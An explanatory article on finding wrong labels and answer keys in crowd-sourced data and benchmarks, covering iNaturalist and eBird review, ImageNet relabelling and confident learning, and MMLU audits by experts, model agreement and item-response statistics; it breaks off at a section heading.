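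Accuracy varies widely between groups. In its third experiment (2024), iNaturalist estimated 81% accuracy for common European fungi, with a margin of error from 68% to 91%. Across all its experiments up to 2025, it estimated 76% for rare North American insects, from a sample of only 74. Sedges, grass-like plants with tiny flowers, accounted for much of the undecided share in the study by White and colleagues. But 50 experts who checked plant records from three national parks in Western Australia found 97% of the Research Grade ones accurate, according to Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia*.

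Professional collections have errors too. White and colleagues scored pressed plants from herbarium collections in the same way and found that 76% were right, 3% were wrong and another 4% were under outdated names. The comparison somewhat favours iNaturalist, because most pressed plants had one image and many iNaturalist records had several.

### Leaving routine records to a program

*Improving Data Quality in eBird* reports that expert reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours on almost 23 million observations since 2002, or about half a minute on each. A well-documented record takes a few seconds to review, but a doubtful one may need an exchange of emails. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, and the queue shows the newest records first, so older ones can wait a long time. When Philadelphia's reviewer stepped down, four people took over her work, according to *Philly eBird Reviewers*,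 a notice from the local birdwatching club, DVOC.

Most projects still depend on experts to check reports. Baker and colleagues looked for information on how 259 ecological schemes from published research check their reports, and found it for 142. Some schemes use more than one method.

| Method | Schemes | Share of the 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checking | 118 | 83% |
| Community consensus | 24 | 17% |
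| Automated checks | 14 | 10% |

All 14 schemes with automated checks also used another method on some of their records. For 117 schemes, 45% of the total, the researchers found no description of any checking. Some of these may check records without saying so publicly.

Baker and colleagues propose a system much like the one eBird already uses, in which automated checks or community votes handle most records and experts see only those that are flagged. Votes suit photographed records of well-known species, while automated checks of place, date and count work without a photograph. Experts would review records of rare and invasive species, species new to the scheme, and any species outside its usual range.

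The proposal would save labour, but Baker and colleagues did not test its recall, which would require experts to check some unflagged records too.

### What carries over to exam questions

Benchmark organisers can run their own expected-range checks. A program can reject a probability above 1 or an answer in the wrong units, and flag a result a thousand times larger than those of similar problems. If several strong AI models agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should check the key. Organisers can repeat this comparison on old items whenever a better model appears, just as eBird reruns its filters.

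A difficulty filter discards the ordinary items, which eBird would accept without review, and keeps the surprising ones, which eBird would flag. Every item that passes the filter therefore needs a reviewer.

As with eBird reports, the more surprising a benchmark answer is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A reference may be enough for a standard fact, but an answer key that differs from the models' answers should come with a full derivation or code that the reviewer can run. A rationale of "well known" is as weak as an eBird comment of "seen well". A benchmark reviewer can solve the question again, whereas an eBird reviewer usually can't see the bird again, so organisers rarely need to reject a surprising answer just because the contributor explained it badly.

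Reviewers need to know the specific field they are reviewing. Several users in iNaturalist's early tests complained that they were sent species from parts of the world they didn't know, and by 2025 iNaturalist was matching checkers to records by both species and country. "Physics" is probably too broad a category for assigning reviewers, as "birds of the world" would be. The review form should also include an "I can't judge this" option, so that nobody approves an answer key they couldn't check, as happened with the lichens.

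Contributors' track records are harder to use. Only 13 of the schemes that Baker and colleagues studied took the contributor's expertise into account. iNaturalist chose its checkers from people who had been the first to suggest a name that others then accepted at least three times. But its staff admitted that someone who labelled 1,000 unknown organisms "honey bee" could qualify by luck, so a useful record has to count failures too. In iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment update*, the staff considered using people's past accuracy to set the Research Grade threshold, but worried that this might turn identification into a game or make the results hard to understand. Most benchmark contributors write too few items for a reliable score. A faulty item is still a good reason to recheck the same person's other items, and eBird's reviewers can likewise hide a whole checklist if they doubt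 its reliability.

Approvals should also lapse when an item changes. iNaturalist users can vote that an identification can't get any more precise. In 2025, iNaturalist found that misuse of this vote had pushed about 20,000 records into the site's lowest category. It also found that many votes no longer made sense because the identification had since changed, and it now cancels these votes when the identification changes. A reviewer's approval of an exam question likewise goes out of date if somebody later rewrites the question or the answer key.

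The hardest exam error to catch is a wrong answer key that is believable in size, has the right units and matches the models' answers. Like four waxwings entered as titmice, it will pass any filter of expected values, so organisers need reviewers to solve a random sample of the items that raised no suspicion.

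## ImageNet: searching a crowd-labelled test set for wrong labels

In the version of ImageNet that researchers use as a benchmark, each item is a photograph, and its answer key is a label naming one of 1,000 classes, such as "pier" or "Saharan horned viper". The labels of the official test set are secret, so researchers usually test models on the validation set, a separate set of 50,000 labelled images. Several teams have relabelled some or all of these images. Their estimates of the label error rate range from under 6% to about 20%, mostly because they looked at different images or counted different things as errors.

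### A yes-or-no question about each image

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers entered each class name and its synonyms into several image search engines, added broader terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in other languages. Every picture therefore had a proposed label before anyone looked at it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then saw sets of these pictures with a definition of the class and picked out the ones that contained the object. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

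Several workers voted on each image, as on Zooniverse. For each class, at least ten people voted on a first sample of images, and the organisers used the results to decide how much agreement the class needed. Images of Burmese cats, for example, needed more votes than images of cats in general. When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found five wrong labels, or 0.3%.

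That figure is far below every later estimate, probably because the organisers, like the workers, judged each proposed label on its own. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that the workers never chose between labels and didn't know what the other classes were. The instructions also told them to ignore other objects. A photograph of a cluttered desk could therefore be accepted as "computer mouse", "desk" or "computer keyboard", depending on which search had found it. A picture of one terrier could be accepted as another breed, because few people can tell ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart.

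Tsipras and colleagues showed 10,000 of the images to new workers, who chose from a short list of likely labels. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from two or more classes. In nearly a third of those, most workers thought the official label did not describe the main object. The researchers also repeated the original yes-or-no question with different labels. For nearly 40% of images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one.

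Some ImageNet classes overlap so much that even careful labellers could not reliably tell them apart. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, as are "laptop" and "notebook". The paper also reports a school bus labelled "passenger car", even though ImageNet has a "school bus" class.

Models can learn which of several correct labels such an answer key tends to use, and two leading models evidently did so with ImageNet. Most pictures in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the key on about 30% of these pictures. The two leading models matched it on 71%.

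Labelling wild animals required knowledge that the workers lacked, and no wildlife expert had helped to create the dataset. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had ecologists check all 13,450 validation images of wild animals and found that 12% of the labels were wrong, with over 90% wrong in some classes. They also found that about 12% of the 269 animal classes overlapped with others.

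### Confident learning, step by step

Checking 50,000 images by hand takes a lot of work, so an auditor may want a program to pick out the most likely errors. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely applicable way to do this. It uses a model that has learned from mostly correct labels, so its predictions tend to differ from the wrong ones.

1. Split the items into four parts, train a model on three of them, and have it predict the fourth. Repeat this until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Otherwise the model might simply have memorised the wrong label.
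2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the model gives to the class on items with that label.
3. Find each item's likely class, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count how many items with each label have each likely class. Where the two differ, the item is a likely confusion.
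5. Scale up the counts to allow for the items left out, which gives an estimate of the number of wrong labels. Then rank all items by the probability of their label minus the highest probability of any other class, and take that number of items from the bottom of the ranking as suspects.

Here is an invented example with eight pictures.

| Picture | Label | Probability of fox | Probability of coyote | Likely class |
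|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | Fox |
| B | Fox | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fox |
| C | Fox | 0.40 | 0.60 | None |
| D | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | Coyote |
| E | Coyote | 0.05 | 0.95 | Coyote |
| F | Coyote | 0.10 | 0.90 | Coyote |
| G | Coyote | 0.15 | 0.85 | Coyote |
| H | Coyote | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fox |

The threshold for fox is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.10)/4 = 0.50, and the threshold for coyote is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30)/4 = 0.75. The counts are:

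| | Likely fox | Likely coyote |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: fox** | 2 | 1 |
| **Label: coyote** | 1 | 3 |

Only three of the four pictures with the label "fox" have a likely class, so the method scales the first row up by 4/3. That gives 1.33 likely confusions in the first row and 1 in the second, or about two wrong labels in all. Picture D has the lowest margin (0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80) and H the next lowest (−0.40), so their labels are the suspected errors.

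Picture C shows why each class has its own threshold. The model assigns a higher probability to coyote than to fox, but it generally gives coyotes high probabilities, so 0.60 is weak evidence. A program that flagged every disagreement between the model and the label would have flagged C as well.

Confident learning assumes that wrong labels are exceptions. If most pictures of coyotes had the label "fox", the model would learn to label coyotes as foxes, and its confident predictions would match the wrong labels. Something like this happened with RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned document pages. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of its test pages, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). Confident learning estimated an error rate of only 2% to 6% and found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels.

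It also needs many items in each class. That rules out most exams, where every question has its own set of answers.

### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular test sets (six of images, three of text and one of sound). Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item. In the two largest sets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items. The workers saw the official label and the model's suggestion in random order, with example pictures of both classes, and chose one, the other, both or neither. The researchers counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the official label.

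| Test set | Items | Flagged | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50 million | 6.8 million | 10.1% |

The average label error rate across all ten test sets was 3.3%. About half of the flagged items were mislabelled. Paying the workers cost only $1,623 because each judgement took about five seconds.

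These rates are lower bounds. To estimate what the search had missed in ImageNet, the researchers had experts examine one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from each class where both existed. At least two experts looked at each image, for 67 seconds on average, and settled disagreements together. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because there are so many unflagged images, their error rate raises the estimate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. By this estimate, the search had found fewer than 30% of the errors.

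However, this error count includes images that show both the official object and the one the model suggested. The official label for such an image is incomplete rather than wrong. These images account for 9 of the 16 percentage points among the unflagged images. Without them, the same data imply that roughly 9% to 11% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, depending on whether the experts' or the workers' verdicts are used for the flagged images.

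The corrections hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but they nearly reversed it on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a new label. NASNet-large, a big model, fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The reversal is partly arithmetic, because an answer that matches an image's old label cannot match its new one. The choice of images may also have contributed, since a ResNet-50 model had picked which images to check and suggested the new labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9% of the test instead of 3%.

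### Labelling the images again

Other teams replaced the yes-or-no question. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people, who gave each of 40,000 images from ImageNet and a newer copy of it all the labels that applied. Beyer and colleagues instead had six models propose labels for the whole validation set. If all six agreed with the official label, the team kept it without a check, which saved half the work but would have preserved any wrong label that the models also chose. For the other 24,889 images, five workers judged up to eight proposed labels side by side. The team combined their votes with the Dawid and Skene method, which matched expert labels better than a simple majority did.

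The relabelling produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no acceptable label. Progress looked slower on the new labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Two years later, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a multi-label version of the test. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were in fact correct, though 40% were obviously wrong to a human.

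The most thorough relabelling so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They trained seven annotators, gave each groups of related classes to study, and had them draw a box around every object a person would notice at first glance. Models suggested labels, which the annotators could ignore. About 12% of the official labels were wrong, a third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. An earlier partial version, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), covered 625 of the classes and reported about 5% for images showing nothing from the 1,000 classes.

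One picture of a sidewinder was wrongly labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes have evolved to look almost the same, and the team identified the one in the picture only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines only once, but the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines didn't cover, such as toy guns and faces in mirrors. At first they tried to label every visible object, but they gave this up because the result depended on how hard each person looked. Differences in how hard people looked may also explain why the share of images with several labels ranges from 11% to 33% across the relabelling projects.

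With the new labels, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 5.1 points higher, but EVA-02, the best of the models trained on ImageNet labels, scored only 0.05 points higher. EVA-02 had probably already learned many of the patterns in the old labels.

Even careful relabelling does not produce a final answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compares the labels from Beyer and colleagues with those from Volkov and colleagues on 48,912 images:

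| | Volkov: official label right | Volkov: official label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Beyer: official label right** | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| **Beyer: official label wrong** | 4,448 | 3,008 |

The two projects agree on 86% of images, but kappa is only about 0.39. Of the images that at least one project calls mislabelled, fewer than a third are on both projects' lists. An error rate of 11% or 15% can therefore be roughly right even when the list of mislabelled images used to calculate it is quite unreliable.

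### Are the hardest images hard or mislabelled?

A difficulty filter also keeps wrongly labelled images, because models fail on those too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Haolin Guo of Meta measured how many wrongly labelled images such filters keep. He used 66 models trained on ImageNet labels to filter the validation images with increasing strictness, and treated the labels from Volkov and colleagues as correct.

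| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11% |
| One common model fails | about 25% | 28% |
| At least 50 of the 66 models fail | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 models fail | 4% | 61% |

The share of wrong labels among the kept images follows from how often each kind of image gets through:

**wrong share among kept images = wrong share overall × (share of wrongly labelled images kept / share of all images kept)**

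The strictest filter keeps only 3.75% of all images but about 21% of the wrongly labelled ones. Since 11.1% of all images are wrongly labelled, 61% of the images it keeps have wrong labels (11.1% × 20.7/3.75). Most of the other images it keeps are correctly labelled but show several objects. Only 11% of the images it keeps are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the models could identify, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark would want.

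Checking the images that remain after filtering solves much of the problem. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 models failed, both relabelling projects found that 444 had a correct label and a single class. Guo tested 36 models that were not used in the filtering. They averaged 22% on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 verified ones, so the verified images are still hard.

ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a model called CLIP failed to recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those he could match to an existing relabelling and check had no correct label. He had to collect new judgements for ImageNet-Hard's other images and for ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that an older model had misclassified, because neither had been relabelled.

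### Correcting for the annotator's own mistakes

A single volunteer judged 200 images from ImageNet-A and 200 of ImageNet-Hard's other images. For each one, the volunteer saw the label and its definition and answered "correct", "wrong" or "unclear", without seeing any model's answer. (The 61% figure does not depend on this person, because it comes from the earlier relabelling of ImageNet.)

Guo mixed in two kinds of check:

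- **Blind repeats.** Twenty images appeared again at least 50 items later. The volunteer gave a definite answer both times on 12 of them, and the two answers always matched. This shows consistency, but someone who always mistakes one lizard for another is consistent too.
- **Gold items.** Thirty ImageNet images had labels that both relabelling projects judged the same way, half of them right and half wrong. The volunteer accepted all 15 right labels, but also accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels on which they gave a definite answer.

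The gold items give two error rates. The false alarm rate is the chance of calling a right label wrong, here 0 out of 15. The miss rate is the chance of calling a wrong label right, here 4 out of 14, or 29%. If *p* is the true share of wrong labels, the annotator will report:

**observed share = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate**

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

**p = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)**

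Excluding unclear images, the volunteer judged 41% of the labels in the ImageNet-Hard sample to be wrong. The corrected share is 0.41/(1 − 0.29), or about 57%. For ImageNet-A, the same correction raises the share from 10% to 14%.

The formula is sound, but its inputs come from very few images. Guo's 95% interval for the ImageNet-Hard figure runs from 40% to 90%. The false alarm rate is just as uncertain, since someone who wrongly rejects one correct label in ten would still have about a 20% chance of making no false rejections on 15 images. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the corrected share for ImageNet-A would be zero. The correction also assumes that the volunteer makes mistakes as often on the benchmark images as on the gold items, which were probably easier because two separate teams had already agreed on them.

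The unclear answers matter even more. The volunteer called 126 of the 450 items (28%) unclear, including 60 of the 200 from ImageNet-A. The share of wrong labels in the ImageNet-A sample would be 7% if all 60 were labelled correctly and 37% if none were. Guo concludes that ImageNet-A's rate of wrong labels is not measurably higher than ImageNet's 11%. That is plausible, since people picked out clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A after the filter, but the sample can't rule out a much higher rate.

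Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged the images, and Guo counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. This rule caught about two-thirds of the labels the volunteer judged wrong in the ImageNet-Hard sample, but only one of the 14 in ImageNet-A.

Guo had planned to use two annotators. With a second person's answers, he could have calculated kappa and seen whether the "unclear" images were ambiguous or the volunteer didn't know the classes.

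## MMLU: finding wrong answer keys with experts and with models

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. Auditors have checked its answer keys by asking experts to read a sample of the questions or by looking for keys that don't fit the way many AI models answered, since confident learning doesn't suit an exam like this.

Most of the questions existed before MMLU did. Graduate and undergraduate students collected them from free online sources such as practice exams and textbook quizzes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, looked up the originals where they could, and found that much had gone wrong in the copying:

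- Some keys name a different option from the source. Many virology questions come from a quiz for a textbook, *Human Virology*. One asks for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and MMLU's key is to send in European and American army teams.
- When a chemistry question ran over several lines, part of the question sometimes became option A, and option D disappeared.
- Some questions lost their context. One in econometrics refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there.
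- Questions in professional law assume US law without saying so.

Truong and colleagues found that some questions originally had five options and lost the correct one when somebody cut the list to four. Other errors have no known cause. One formal logic key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although both mean "F and L, but not C".

### MMLU-Redux: 100 questions from every subject

Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 of them checked these 5,700 questions by hand. They called the result MMLU-Redux. For each question, the annotator searched the web for the original and compared its answer with MMLU's, but could overrule both. If there was no original, the annotator consulted textbooks, government websites and similar sources. The annotators then followed a decision tree, which stops at the first fault:

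1. Is the question clear and complete? If not, it is an unclear question.
2. Are the options clear? If not, it has unclear options.
3. How many options are right? If the answer is none, or more than one, that is the fault.
4. Is the one right option the key? If not, the key is wrong.

The subjects vary greatly in size, so the estimate for the whole of MMLU gives each one a weight:

**faulty share = sum over subjects of (subject's share of all questions × faulty share of its sample)**

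The result is 6.49%, or about 910 questions. These are some of the subjects behind it:

| Subject | Questions | Faulty in sample of 100 | Of these, wrong key | Estimated faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 33 | 95 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | 3 | 42 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 21 | 25 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | 2 | 276 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
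| College physics | 102 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Virology has the highest error rate, but professional law accounts for about 30% of all faulty questions because it has so many questions. Professional law is also the main source of uncertainty in the estimate of MMLU's overall error rate. Given sampling error alone, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 7.5%.

Only 1.4% of MMLU's questions have a wrong key in the strict sense, and another 0.6% have no right option. The rest of the 6.49% with errors are unclear questions (2.5%), questions with several right answers (1.5%) and questions with unclear options (0.4%). A very good model can still match the key on many of those, so its score can exceed 93.5%.

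Whether wording is unclear is also a matter of judgement. Three annotators independently checked five of the worst subjects. Their agreement on whether a question was faulty, measured by kappa, was 0.95 in college chemistry and 1.0 in formal logic, but only 0.64 to 0.71 in human sexuality, virology and logical fallacies.

With 57 subjects and 14 annotators, many subjects probably had no specialist. The annotators found only one faulty question in 100 in each of clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Two licensed medical professionals later read the questions in those subjects that Truong and colleagues' program had flagged as most suspicious, and found several kinds of fault. Some questions referred to a missing photograph, and in one, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during hard exercise, when it rises. The true error rate in specialist subjects may therefore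 be higher than the MMLU-Redux estimate.

### What the faults did to the rankings

Gema and colleagues conclude that the faults are serious enough to change which model ranks first. On the virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on a public leaderboard but first once they removed the faulty questions.

That jump is smaller than it looks. The leaderboard ranked more than 50 models, while the new ranking covered only ten, and Llama had been eighth among those ten on the leaderboard. The sample had only 43 error-free virology questions. Llama and three other models tied for first place with 40 right answers, and the last model had 37.

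Another reported change, the fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score from 91% to 43%, can't be due to faulty questions. At 91%, GPT-4 had missed 12 of the subject's 131 questions. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound questions in the sample, it would have answered the other 71 correctly, or 86%. The two scores probably come from runs with different prompts or graders.

In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and sometimes better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the published keys. That is possible, but most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several right answers, and a model can match the key on those without having seen it.

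### Asking a model to review the questions

Gema and colleagues also tested whether four language models of the time could find the faulty questions. Without outside sources, the best recall was 49%, from Claude 3 Opus. With five relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia for each question, its recall rose to 83%, but it then flagged so many sound questions that only about one flag in six was right. (This precision is an estimate from the combined scores that the researchers published.)

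Newer models are more selective reviewers. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical benchmark on which twelve models had already been tested. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received 612 questions in shuffled order, without the models' answers. It chose its own answer to each question before judging the key. Whenever it flagged a key as wrong, a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined the question. The flag stood only if the second reviewer also rejected the key.

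| Questions | Number | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 |

The 60 flags in the middle row were mostly for ambiguity (39) or an equally good alternative answer (15). Only four were for a wrong key and two for an outdated one.

The last row is weak evidence that the auditor raises few false alarms. Every model agreed with the key on those 60 questions, so another model was likely to agree too. A better test would use hard questions whose keys clinicians had already confirmed.

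### When every model rejects the key

A cheaper method needs no reviewer at first. An organiser runs several models on the test and looks for questions where they all give the same answer but the key gives a different one.

According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key.

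In one case, an American buys an entertainment system made in China, and the question is what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP is consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If the system costs $500, consumption and imports both rise by $500, and the two changes cancel out.

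The key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One of the other two had no fully correct option, and in the second, experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. Six cases remain unresolved.

- **Precision** is 63/69, or 91%, if the six unresolved keys are all right. It is 100% if they are all wrong.
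- **Recall** can be measured on the 85 wrong keys in the set that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The 12 models unanimously opposed 34 of them, so recall is 34/85, or 40%.

The other 29 wrong keys were new. If the rule catches 40% of all wrong keys and found 63, there are about 63/0.4 = 158 in total, or 2.9% of the questions. The total could be higher, because errors obvious to human annotators are probably also the easiest for models to detect. It could be lower if some of MMLU-Redux's corrections are wrong.

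Recall is low partly because the check misses a wrong key if even one of the 12 models disagrees with the rest. Suppose that each model has a 93% chance of answering correctly when the key is wrong, and that their mistakes are independent. All 12 would then answer correctly on only 0.93¹² = 42% of such questions. The model that disagrees may have made an ordinary mistake, or may have memorised MMLU's key from a website. Requiring only 10 of the 12 models to agree would catch more wrong keys but also flag more correct ones.

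### Questions that weak models pass and strong models fail

Truong and colleagues, at Stanford University, use more of the information in the models' answers. Their method starts from the common practice of summing up a model's performance in one number, its total score. If the total tells us everything about a model's ability that the separate answers could, then a formula called the Rasch model must describe every question:

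**chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, whether easy or hard. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass doesn't fit this pattern, and a wrong key is a common reason. Strong models find the right answer and get no credit, while some weak models make a mistake that happens to match the key.

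In this invented example, six models answer five questions, and 1 means that the answer matched the key.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Correlation with total** | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.78 | |

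Questions 3 and 5 look equally hard because half of the models pass each one. The models that pass question 3 have an average total score of 3.67, compared with 2 for those that fail it. For question 5, the averages are reversed.

The method offers three statistics for detecting such questions. A sound question should score above zero on each of them.

The **item-total correlation** is the one in the bottom row. If *p* is the share of models that pass the question, it is:

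**correlation = (average total of models that pass − average total of models that fail) × √(p(1 − p)) / standard deviation of the totals**

For question 5 this is (2 − 3.67) × 0.5 / 1.07 = −0.78.

The **tetrachoric correlation** compares two questions. It assumes that a continuous skill lies behind each question and that a model passes if its skill is above some threshold. It then estimates how closely the two skills go together. Its sign depends on four counts:

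**(passed both × failed both) − (passed only the first × passed only the second)**

For questions 3 and 4 this is 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6, so they are positively correlated. For questions 4 and 5 it is 0 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −6. The method averages each question's correlations with all the others.

The **scalability coefficient** also uses a question's covariances with the other questions. It is the sum of these covariances divided by the variation expected from chance, so a clearly negative value is unlikely to be noise.

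None of these can be calculated for a question that every model fails, because the models' results on it don't differ. An organiser therefore also needs the unanimity rule.

### How well the statistics worked

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had experts read the 50 most suspicious in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 were faulty (84% precision). On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier careful revision had missed.

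One GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The question and its key, 7, are both correct, but the grader rejected "$7.00". The pattern of the models' answers exposed this fault because some good models write prices with two decimal places.

Recall was weaker. Many of GSM8K's known faulty questions were near the top of each statistic's list, but checking further down turned up few more. The three statistics also missed different faulty questions, so combining them helps.

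The method's precision rose with the number of models and the number of companies that made them, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. An organiser with a new benchmark will rarely have results from that many models.

To save the experts' time, Truong and colleagues also tried a first pass by a language model. They gave OpenAI's o1 100 GSM8K questions, each with its key and some models' answers, and asked whether the item was faulty and why. They report a precision of 98%. But about 30 of the 100 items were faulty, and in roughly 28 of those the fault was in the grader. The test therefore shows that o1 can recognise "$7.00" and "7" as the same answer. The sample contained only about one wrong key and one ambiguous question, so it provides almost no evidence of how well o1 finds those.

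The assumption of a single ability can also fail. Suppose a general exam includes one question about Thai grammar. A small model made in Thailand may answer it correctly and do badly on everything else, while larger models from elsewhere do the opposite. The question's correlation with the total score could then be negative even though the question is sound. Truong and colleagues show that when a test measures several abilities, correlations stay positive if models strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others and no ability makes a right answer less likely. These conditions probably hold for most school subjects, but less so for a test that mixes languages or combines knowledge with safety.

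In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, one prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a story that relies on a negative stereotype. Some models took the word literally and wrote about a bird, which earned them a better safety score than models that understood the prompt. The negative correlation in this case indicated a real fault.

### Fitting a curve to each question

Land and Bikel also look for keys that strong models reject, but they fit a separate curve to each question. Their method comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use to describe how the chance of a right answer depends on ability. Each curve has four parameters:

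**chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(ability − b))**

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is the curve's steepness. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c*, and a very strong one with probability *d*. However hard the question is, *d* should be close to 1 if the question is sound and close to 0 if the key is wrong.

The method first estimates every model's ability from questions that behave normally. Then it fits two curves to each question, one with *d* fixed at 1 and one with *d* fixed at 0, and asks which makes the observed answers more probable. This invented example has four models and a question that only the weakest "passes":

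| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Matches the key? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chance of a match if *d* = 1 | 33.9% | 62.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| Chance of a match if *d* = 0 | 44.0% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.9% |

(The first curve has *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, and the second has *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.5.)

With *d* = 1, the probability of these four results is 0.339 × 0.375 × 0.089 × 0.013, or about 0.00015. With *d* = 0, it is 0.440 × 0.750 × 0.940 × 0.991, or about 0.31. The results are about 2,000 times as likely with *d* = 0, so the question goes near the top of the list for review.

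Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. MMLU was not one of them, but some of the items descend from it. They also tried simpler rules on the same answers:

| How the rule ranks items | Wrong labels among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two curves | 95% |
| How many of the ten strongest models reject the key | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the other items | 88% |
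| How many of all 114 models reject the key | 73.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from relying on the strongest models. An organiser can do nearly as well without fitting curves by counting how many of the ten best models reject each answer key.

The curves also need a large panel of models. Among the top 100 items, precision fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting how many rejected the answer key did slightly better, at 75%.

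### Errors that pass from one benchmark to another

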